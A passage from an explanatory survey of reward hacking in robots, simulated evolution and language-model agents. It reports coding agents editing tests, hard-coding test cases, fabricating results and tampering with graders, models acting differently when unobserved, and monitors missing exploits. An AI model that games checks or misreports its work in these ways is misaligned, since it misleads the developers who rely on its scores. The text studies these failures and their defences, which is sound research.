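| TravelPlanner, 1.5 billion parameters | 33.8% | 34.9% | Partial credit, then phased out |
| TravelPlanner, 3 billion | 46.6% | 49.9% | Partial credit, then phased out |
| TravelPlanner, 7 billion | 60.9% | 62.8% | Partial credit throughout |
| AppWorld | 79.5% | 77.7% | Partial credit |
| Tool calls with a simulated user | 68% | 54% | Step rewards |
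| ALFWorld | 14.8% | 53.9% | Teacher's guidance |

The two largest differences are the hardest to interpret. The tool-calling runs used different learning rates, which account for 70% of the gap, according to the paper. The ALFWorld agent's teacher supplied information about which actions to take, so that result is better evidence about imitation than about reward. For TravelPlanner, the table gives the best of three hinted rewards at each model size, which biases the comparison in favor of hints. Even so, hints gained only one to three points over the final reward, much less than imitation or larger models did. Both the TravelPlanner and the AppWorld agents received partial credit at the end of an attempt, so neither experiment tests rewards for single steps.

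It is also unclear whether agents need better individual steps to succeed at long tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested this on FrozenLake, a small grid game where a program can calculate every move's exact value. Training improved the agents' success on whole tasks, but it did not consistently improve their individual moves and sometimes made them worse.

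### Collecting the hints

Software agents can get stuck on hints, much as the brick-stacking arm did. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a model that looks up evidence before it judges long answers. When the model was rewarded for using its search tool whether or not its verdict was right, it searched too much. When only the verdict was rewarded, its searches were cursory. The final version rewarded searching only when the verdict was correct.

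Hu and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded the agent each turn for its total progress so far instead of its new progress. More attempts ran out of room for text before the agent submitted anything. The average score was still 29%, but the agent fully solved only one of the 18 tasks in five tries, instead of two. An agent that has nearly finished can keep collecting this reward by carrying on, as an arm can by holding its brick. But Hu and colleagues also changed how training assigned credit, so that each turn counted only its own reward. Earlier turns therefore got no credit for a later success, which could explain some of the delay.

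An agent can also earn reward by appearing diligent. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether an agent follows good working habits, such as testing a repair and trying again. An agent can score well by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. *Lean4AgenticRL* therefore subtracts points for repeated or empty commands and never adds points for good habits, so the agent can't gain from this part of the reward.

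*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) instead caps the reward for tool calls. Its agent earns 0.1 for each valid call, up to a total of 1, plus 1 for success or −1 for failure. Ten pointless calls followed by failure earn 0, while success after ten calls earns 2. The cap keeps the score for success above the score for failure, but failed attempts with more calls still score higher than those with fewer, so when every attempt fails, the number of calls is the only difference the agent can learn from.

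Another option is to phase out hints once the agent no longer needs them. *AtomicRL* (2026) does this with robots that handle objects. Frequent rewards helped while success was rare, but later seemed to draw training towards small local gains, so the developers gradually reduced them. Wu and colleagues tried the same with travel planning. Phasing out partial credit gave the best results for their two smaller models but the worst for the largest, which did better with partial credit throughout.

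### When a good start narrows the search

A model that quickly finds one way to earn reward may never look for a better one. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this with small grid puzzles that safety researchers designed in 2017 for simpler agents. The model sees the grid as text and picks a move. Its prompt doesn't explain the goal or the rewards. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which is used for training, and a hidden score, which measures what the designers wanted. In some puzzles the two are the same. Çağatan and Zhao trained models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four puzzles.

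In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, and it earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. Models of all four sizes learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned about 22 points of observed reward by doing this, but their hidden score was near 0, while full laps would score about 50. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to too little exploration, because the models were competent enough to find the nearest reward at once, and training reinforced that behavior before they had ever tried a lap.

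Their other results suggest that the reward was also at fault. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the puzzle, but its observed reward was only 24, compared with a hidden score of 48. If the two sets of runs are comparable, a full lap earns hardly more than stepping back and forth, and a model that tried laps would have gained little extra reward by continuing. That resembles the circling bicycle, whose reward favoured the wrong behaviour.

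The same goes for Absent Supervisor, where the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. Çağatan and Zhao added a prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. The model explored more at first, then found the shortcut and settled on it. Better exploration could not have solved the problem, because the shortcut earned more points when the supervisor was absent.

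Island Navigation is cleaner evidence of a failure to explore, because its observed reward is the same as the hidden score. The agent loses a point per step until it reaches the goal or walks into the water, either of which ends the episode. Models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. They apparently mistook it for the goal, and they also lost fewer points by ending the episode quickly than by wandering. One of the 14-billion-parameter runs reached the goal reliably, with a score of about 45, but the result did not hold across runs. Four stronger models scored between 44 and 46 with no training on the puzzle. Models that were capable enough at the start therefore didn't need hints on this puzzle, but training led weaker models to settle on a poor strategy. On the remaining puzzle, Distributional Shift, models of every size learned well.

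Several standard remedies failed. A longer record of past moves did not help, and neither did an algorithm that compares different actions taken from the same position. Çağatan and Zhao also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varying its word choice. A small bonus changed nothing on the puzzles where models had failed, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent. They point out that a model can vary its wording without sticking with a different plan for many moves.

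However, they tested only groups of four attempts. If a model tries a better strategy in 5% of its attempts, a group of four has a 19% chance of including it at least once, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance. The failed remedies therefore don't rule out the approach that worked for Pu and colleagues, at least on puzzles where the better strategy also earns more reward.

Pu and colleagues found that training can narrow the search even with large groups. They normally penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Without that penalty, the variety of its output collapsed after about 70 of the 90 rounds, and its success rate on a set of development tasks stalled at 81.6%, compared with 87.3% with it. They reject the stronger claim that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Their trained model completed 86.9% of the standard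 test tasks with a single attempt at each, while the untrained one completed 58.9%, counting the best of four attempts. But with several hundred attempts, the untrained model might have solved many of the remaining tasks.

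## What happens when the measure of success sees only part of the task?

In the Absent Supervisor puzzle, the agent took the shortcut because the penalty applied only while a supervisor was present. Most measures of success have a similar gap. A scoring program checks only a camera image, an output file or a few test cases, so it gives the same reward to any two attempts that look the same in what it checks.

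### A hand in front of the camera

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and video-game agents with a reward model learned from a person's choices instead of a hand-written reward. The person compared pairs of short clips of the agents' behaviour, and kept comparing new clips as training changed that behaviour. According to OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

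The post also describes a failure. OpenAI wanted a robot to grasp an object. The robot instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. If o(s) is the image that the camera records in state s, then

o(hovering hand) ≈ o(grasping hand)

and any reward that depends only on the image is about the same for both. Training then has no reason to prefer the grasp, which is also harder to achieve. More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped, because the judges lacked information and not practice. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could estimate depth, which dealt with this particular illusion. The post doesn't say how often the robot hovered, or how its training went without the lines.

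### The wrong drawer

Many robots now train against reward models that score camera images without a person watching each attempt. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment, which the 2017 anecdote lacks. Their simulated robot has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres, with the drawer above it already partly open. They count an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot fails the task and opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further.

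Before reinforcement learning, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it with rewards from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from the instruction and eight frames of the attempt. For comparison, they trained the same initial policy on the simulator's measurement of task completion. They also tried a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and the training recipe that Robometer's developers published. They tested every trained policy on the same 512 starting situations.

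| Reward used in training | Correct drawer (change in points) | Wrong drawer (change in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs raised both rates. The small increase under the simulator's measurement could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +5 points. The reward was the only difference between the two sets of runs, so it caused the extra wrong-drawer failures.

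Luo and colleagues also compared individual attempts before and after training, using a second initial policy. Across five Robometer runs, 302 attempts that had failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong drawer became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. Training had mostly replaced aimless attempts with purposeful ones, some of which were aimed at the wrong drawer.

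The effect carried over to a real Franka Research 3 arm. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. Three policies trained with Robometer in simulation did so in 24.2% of another 120 trials, divided among them. Policies trained on the simulator's measurement did so 10.0% of the time. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measurement. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few trials. The interval for the 14-point gap in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and the simulator's measurement runs from about 4 to 25 points.

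### Why the reward model looked accurate

Robometer passed two checks that developers commonly run on reward models. It distinguished successes from failures, and the success rate then rose during training.

The usual measure for the first check is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the initial policy's attempts. It was 0.539, hardly better than chance, when the only failures included were wrong-drawer failures.

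The overall figure is an average, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the initial policy's 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures, or 17%. The other 352 made little progress, and Robometer recognised them easily, with an AUROC of .914. So

0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 ≈ .850

Even a reward model that scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success would get about .76 on this set. A high figure therefore mainly shows that the model can recognise attempts in which little happens.

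When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to opening the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores apparently depended on the kind of task, not on which drawer the instruction specified.

### Which failures grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula that also applies to much of the training of language models. A common training objective is the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀:

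E[ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

Here y is an attempt, r(y) its score, and π(y) the probability that the new policy produces it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. β sets the size of the penalty, so a small β means strong optimisation.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another can't improve the total. That requires the expression in the outer brackets to have the same value for every attempt. Solving for π gives

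π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 17% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 14%, and fails in other ways in 69%. Suppose also that these outcomes get invented scores of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1, respectively, and that β is 0.5.

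| Outcome | Before | Factor exp(r/β) | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 3.32 | 0.564 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 3.00 | 0.421 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 1.22 | 0.843 | 46% |

Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though they score lower than successes. With a large β, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all attempts, which is about 0.25 here. The real robot's figures were similar. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. After training, about 27% of attempts succeeded and about 25% were wrong-drawer failures.

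When optimisation is stronger, a small difference in scores can lead to very different results. The next table repeats the calculation with smaller values of β, and again with a wrong-drawer score of 0.65 instead of 0.55.

| β | Success / wrong drawer, if the wrong drawer scores 0.55 | Success / wrong drawer, if it scores 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% / 14% | 17% / 14% |
| 0.5 | 31% / 23% | 29% / 27% |
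| 0.1 | 65% / 33% | 42% / 57% |
| 0.02 | 94% / 6% | 9% / 91% |

The fault eventually disappears in the first case and takes over in the second. A developer who watched only the success rate would see it rise in both cases, until it fell late in the second. In practice, scores vary within each outcome, so strong optimisation favours whichever outcome has the highest individual scores. Luo and colleagues saw this happen in a restricted version of the drawer task, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that determined its movements. The policy settled on the highest-scoring sequences, wrong-drawer failures took over, and success collapsed in both runs.

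### A prediction made before training

The formula uses only the initial policy's attempts and their scores, so it can give a warning before training starts. Luo and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube stood nearby as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly took the place of stacking the target. In this task, the decoy's score should therefore be compared with the target's score instead of the average score of all attempts.

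Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with whichever cube was in the second position. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks when a near-red decoy was in the second position, but not when the two cubes swapped places or when training mixed the near-red decoy with a blue one. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two, where success reached 88% and 84%.

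Across nine sets of training runs on the two tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the learned reward would produce more wrong-object failures than a true reward. Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, while a single training run needed 5,040. But someone has to know which failure to look for and label it, and the formula can't score behaviour that the initial policy never shows. Luo and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation when training changes the whole policy, because such training also creates new behaviour.

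The researchers' repair removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, they copy the final state, return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, render the images again, and have Robometer score them. A robot that opened only the upper drawer now appears to have done nothing. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's own measurement. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

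Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A cruder rule, giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged other drawers. The repair also depends on a simulator that can reposition objects. A developer training on a physical robot would need some other way to give the reward model an image of the reset scene.

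### When the rule applies to language models

Nothing in the formula is specific to robots, so it should also apply to a language model when a learned judge scores the answers, training keeps the model fairly close to its starting point, and the model already produces the bad answers often enough for developers to measure their average score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common set-up that fits the first two conditions. A language model scores each answer against a list of criteria, and the training objective includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model being trained from moving far from its starting point. The score is the sum of true quality, the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and noise.

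*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same formula to models that agree with a user's false belief. The researchers took questions that included a mistaken suggestion from the user and, for each one, generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model draft several answers to each question and return the one with the highest score. Drafting more answers made agreement more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and rarer on the others. The formula predicts these changes, but the experiment only selected among finished answers and did not train the model. The mathematics also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation.

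The condition about frequency matters because a tiny probability may still be tiny after it is multiplied. Suppose a model uses an exploit once in 10,000 answers, and the exploit scores 0.8 higher than everything else. Under the formula, the exploit's new rate is 0.05% with β = 0.5 but 23% with β = 0.1. Developers would probably never see the exploit in advance if they sampled only a few hundred answers.

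Some training has no KL penalty at all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this case with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems while another language model judged its answers. Several judges accepted empty or meaningless responses, or bare claims of correctness. Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model produced each of 14 such patterns before training (p) and how often the judge accepted it (a). With 256 answers per training step, a pattern collects about

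256 × p × a

rewards per step at the start. A pattern that makes up 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time collects about six. In all 12 of the main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest value. The judge's acceptance rate alone picked out the right pattern in only six.

These runs also show that a more accurate judge can be worse to train against. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges, and the one with higher accuracy on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%) accepted two of the worst patterns more than 60% of the time. The model learned to exploit that judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate judge in one of three. As with the drawers, the average accuracy came from easy cases and hid the ones that the model would learn to exploit during training.

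The result from Lyu and colleagues is good evidence about which loophole a model finds first, but much weaker evidence about how often models find one in ordinary training. The original model almost never produced these patterns, with 19 instances in 174,760 answers, so they first trained it on data that contained them. In three runs without this step, the model did not exploit the judge within 300 training steps.

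One proposed remedy for longer training is to vary which criteria the judge uses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the criteria at every training step, so the model can't rely on satisfying any particular one. Removing 30% to 50% worked best. The full list still has to cover what developers care about, because removing criteria at random doesn't add any that are missing.

### Tests that contradict the task

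Software tests give clearer results than a learned judge, but they check only particular inputs, so it is usually hard to tell from a pass whether an agent solved the problem or exploited the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by making honest success impossible. The researchers took problems from two existing coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written task. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. In one version they changed a single expected answer, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions told the agent to follow the written task, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if the tests were faulty, so any pass counts as cheating.

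On SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with directly contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered answer. To pass, agents edited the tests, wrote programs that recognised particular test cases, or returned objects that falsely counted as equal to the expected answer. Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

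Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the short problems. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 only to implement the task, pass the tests and leave them unmodified, it cheated on more than 85% of the contradictory problems, compared with 1% under the strictest instructions. On SWE-bench, a similar change lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Allowing models to stop and ask for a person to intervene worked better there. It reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

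Newer models differ even more from one another. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave each model 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120, although it had rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120. High capability evidently doesn't make cheating inevitable, at least on tasks of this kind.

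### When an honest solution exists

Impossible tasks may exaggerate the problem, because an agent can pass them only by cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) therefore uses tasks that agents can solve properly. These six-step tasks involve cleaning data and training a model on it, searching logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing records from several files. A hidden program checks the results, and separate rules flag exploits in the agent's commands and files, so an attempt can count as both correct and exploitative.

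Thaman tested 13 models, the newest from late 2025. Their exploit rates on the standard tasks ranged from 0% to 13.9%. He also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
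| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The difference in their exploitation rates suggests that reinforcement learning increased exploitation, but doesn't prove it, because the rest of their later training also differed. No model's rate fell on the harder versions, though the increase for either Claude model on its own could be due to chance. Thaman's detection rules may also miss exploits that nobody anticipated, in which case the true rates are higher.

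Thaman gives two typical examples. In one, o3 had to find certain records in a large log, but found an index of the answers next to the data and copied it. In the other, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model, but found that the visible checker checked only the format of the report and made up plausible results.

Several experiments have found that difficulty encourages exploitation. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 tasks and found that more of them tried to cheat on the harder tasks. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems, which they attribute to how the training algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts. In a group of eight where only the exploit earns a reward, GRPO gives it a score of +2.65. If six honest attempts also pass and one fails, the exploit gets only +0.38. Training therefore reinforces a successful exploit about seven times as strongly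 when no honest attempt passes.

*Coding or Cheating?* also concludes that Anthropic has resolved the reward hacking reported earlier in its recent models, citing Claude Opus 4.8. The Cursor audit makes that conclusion doubtful outside these 20 tasks, because the same model often looked up known solutions in the audit, and an agent that never edits a test may still use an answer it finds.

*CheatBench* (2026) tests the newest models in these comparisons, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It places clues to the answers where an agent may find them, in tasks such as working out where a photograph was taken or designing a protein. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than three newer models from OpenAI and Google, and used fewer of those they found. Krakovna and colleagues expected this pattern from stronger algorithms.

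### Who can reach the verifier?

The drawer robot and the cheating coding agent both exploit an incomplete measure, but the coding agent may also be able to tamper with its grader. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that benchmarks such as SWE-bench run their tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, which a cheating agent controls. A robot arm can seldom tamper with its grader, because moving its joints can change what the camera sees but can't alter Robometer.

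Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, show how a model can learn to use such access. They trained two small language models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that ran the tests, without suggesting that they do so. At first, the models replaced the tests in many attempts, but their own programs still failed the new ones. After about ten training steps, both models went back to trying to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded, and from about step 25 they again replaced the tests, this time with code that checked nothing. The same sequence appeared with five random seeds.

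Easier problems kept one of the two models from resuming gaming the tests. The other, which had solved fewer problems, resumed anyway. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models resumed gaming the tests sooner. They developed a penalty for such attempts based on the model's internal activity, but acknowledge that denying the agent access to the tests is generally simpler.

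An agent may be able to change its score without editing the tests. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models at Meta with a standard testing program that runs the submitted code and also loads other files submitted with it. A submission can therefore interfere with how the program reports its results. To audit the scores, Hu and colleagues also evaluated the same submissions with a strict evaluator, which ran the solution in a separate process and compared the answers itself. During training, the pass rate under the standard program rose above the strict one for all four models, mostly because of three tricks that MacDiarmid and colleagues had already studied. The models had earlier read documents about the testing environment, so the experiment doesn't show how readily a model would discover the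 tricks alone.

Restricting access works well against such faults. Thaman protected the evaluation files, removed material that agents didn't need, checked each step, and made the graders stricter. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable problems because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Making the tests read-only let agents use them but not edit them. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by changing the tests.

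### What restricted access leaves open

Read-only tests don't stop an agent from writing a program that recognises the test cases. GPT-5.6 Sol never touched the test file in its 103 cheating attempts. Under Meta's strict evaluator, some of the two Qwen models' passes were also false, mostly because the models had written the expected answers into their programs. As with the drawer problem, a test that checks only the listed cases can't distinguish a general solution from a list of memorised answers.

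*SpecBench* (2026) measures this fault by comparing how many visible tests an agent's program passes with how many it passes from a set the agent can't see. The difference was larger on more complex tasks. Some agents had stored the visible tests in lookup tables. Others had written features that worked separately but failed in combination, which may be ordinary poor engineering. Either way, the visible score was too high. Using the unseen tests as a training reward would help only as far as they cover the task.

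A test can also be wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, gave models working on programming problems false feedback from faulty tests. In one example, a model began with a correct program, changed it to satisfy a wrong test, and then failed most of the hidden tests. The models could change only their own programs, so this failure doesn't require an attack on the verifier. Adding examples of false feedback to the training data made models more likely to keep a correct program, but did not eliminate the problem.

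| Fault | Does restricting access cure it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits the tests | Yes | Read-only or hidden tests |
| Answers lie next to the task | Yes | Remove them |
| Submitted code alters the reported result | Yes | Run the code separately and compare answers outside it |
| The program handles only known test cases | Not if the agent can read or infer them | Fresh cases that cover more of the task |
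| The checker examines only the format | No | Recompute the result |
| The test contradicts the task | No | Correct the test, or let the agent report it |

Developers can also have another language model read the agent's work and look for exploits. In *ImpossibleBench*, such monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating attempts on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger software projects. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 artificial records of coding sessions, about half of which contained an exploit. On a measure that counts both missed exploits and false alarms, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when it saw each record alongside others and 45% when it saw each record alone. Models had more trouble with exploits they could recognise only by understanding the code's purpose. If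 developers use such a monitor's verdict as part of the reward, an agent can still receive the full reward for exploits the monitor misses.

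## What do robots learn from errors in simulated physics?

Errors in simulated physics, like the one that let a walker slide along the ground, can make a reward fail even when it measures exactly what the designer cares about.

Developers can look for such problems by scoring the same policy in simulation and on a real robot. Wong, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators*, express the reality gap as the difference:

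G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π)

Here π is the policy and ψ is any score for which higher is better. A policy that succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts and 60% of real ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. Aljalbout and colleagues call the absolute value of this difference the performance gap. They use "reality gap" only for differences between the simulated and real environments.

Rearranging the formula shows why training in simulation is risky:

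ψ_sim(π) = ψ_real(π) + G(π)

Training maximises the robot's score in simulation. It can raise that score by making the robot better at the real task or by widening the gap between the simulated score and the real one, and the algorithm treats the two alike. The best policy would still score highest if the simulator overrated every policy by the same amount, but a worse one can score highest if the simulator overrates some more than others. Suppose an ordinary gait scores 10 in both simulation and reality, while a strange one scores 12 in simulation and 2 in reality. Training picks the strange one. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect "Simulation Optimization Bias" and warn that the resulting behaviour can damage a robot.

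### Two causes of a gap

A policy may do worse in reality simply because it encounters conditions that were missing from its training. *PGDG* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that learned in simulation to handle a box. The simulated box was rigid, but the real one was cardboard, which compressed under the robot's touch and slipped. The policy had learned from generated demonstrations, so the error did not come from a search for reward.

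A policy may also do worse because its simulated score came from a mistake in the simulator. Only this is a reward failure, since the policy is rewarded for something physically impossible. Developers can't tell the cause from the size of G, so they have to look at how the policy got its score. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a weak grip that holds only because the simulated friction is too high. That is a reward failure only if the error led training to favor the weak grip over a sounder one.

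Simulator errors can also make G negative. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a test in which a robot put a can in the right place and the can then shot away. The can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single physics step, with no part of the robot touching it. The episode counted as a policy failure. A video shows the can flying but not what launched it, so the paper's auditing tool records every physics step, replays the episode exactly, and reruns it with one simulator setting changed.

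### Exploits found by simulated evolution

Many of the best-known exploits come from simulated evolution, not reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of designs and makes altered copies of the best ones. The designs don't learn from individual rewards, but their scores determine which ones survive, so an error in the simulator can mislead the search as it can in reinforcement learning. The cases that follow are from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

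In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a program for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program controls the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They had created forces too large for the computer to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, like an old odometer, so the simulator sometimes recorded no force at all and gave a perfect score.

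Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures that exploited the way his simulator handled time. It used the Euler method, which calculates each new position as if the speed stayed constant during the step:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v(t) · Δt

This works well for slow movement but adds energy to fast movement. For a weight bouncing on a spring f times per second, the method multiplies the energy at every step by

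1 + (2πfΔt)²

With steps of a hundredth of a second, the weight gains about 0.4% more energy per step when it bounces once per second and 39% when it bounces ten times per second. Sims's swimming creatures exploited this kind of error by twitching small body parts very quickly, which shot them through the water. His jumping creatures found a different bug that threw them into the air when they knocked two corners of their own bodies together.

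In a later project by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, whose lowest parts sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, which added energy that let them vibrate across the floor. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size, and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

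Such repairs fix only the errors that somebody has noticed. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, their evolutionary algorithm put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected their model, but the algorithm then found a solution that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The collection's robot that walked on its elbows did not exploit an error in the simulated physics.

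### Exploits found by reinforcement learning

Agents trained with reinforcement learning exploit similar errors. Wong and colleagues describe simulated navigation agents that learned to slide along walls because the simulator let them keep moving after a collision. Across policies, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.603 with the default sliding and rose to 0.875 when researchers tuned the collision settings. Before the tuning, simulated scores were a poor guide both to how well each policy would perform in the real world and to which policy was better.

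At ETH Zurich, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a soft robotic fish that swims by moving its tail with a single motor. Their simulator calculates thrust from the tail's speed at each instant and keeps no record of how the water is already moving. If A is the size of a stroke and f the number of strokes per second, then

v = A · 2πf, and thrust ∝ v²

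In the simulation, a 20-degree stroke once a second and a 2-degree flutter ten times a second produce the same thrust. Real fish swim with large strokes that shed vortices, which the model leaves out. When the policy could set the motor's angle freely, it learned to flutter. Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy made its strokes smaller and faster. Maloney and colleagues never tried the fluttering policy on the physical robot fish, so they don't know how much worse it would have swum.

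Some robots now practise in a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined one for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The public recording for training it contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls. A simulator trained only on this recording has little basis for predicting falls, so a policy may be able to earn reward in it with movements that would topple a real robot. Singh trained policies in such simulators and tested them in a conventional physics model, where all of them fell or stood still.

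Greater accuracy didn't solve the problem. Singh also took the developers' trained simulator, which did produce walking policies, and trained 18 copies of it further on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the physics model's behaviour better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced failing policies. As with the reward model for the drawer robot, average accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy in the cases that mattered in training. Singh did not test any of the policies on a real robot.

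### Charging for work in both directions

Designers can sometimes change the reward so that an error no longer pays. In *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*, Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained a small four-legged robot to cross stairs, gaps and stepping stones. Their reward includes a penalty for mechanical work, to encourage an efficient gait:

−|τ · q̇|

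Here τ is the list of torques at the robot's 12 joints, and q̇ is the list of the joints' speeds. Multiplying each torque by the speed of its joint and adding up the results gives the motors' total power, or work per second. Work is positive when the motors drive the legs and negative when the legs drive the motors, as in braking after a jump.

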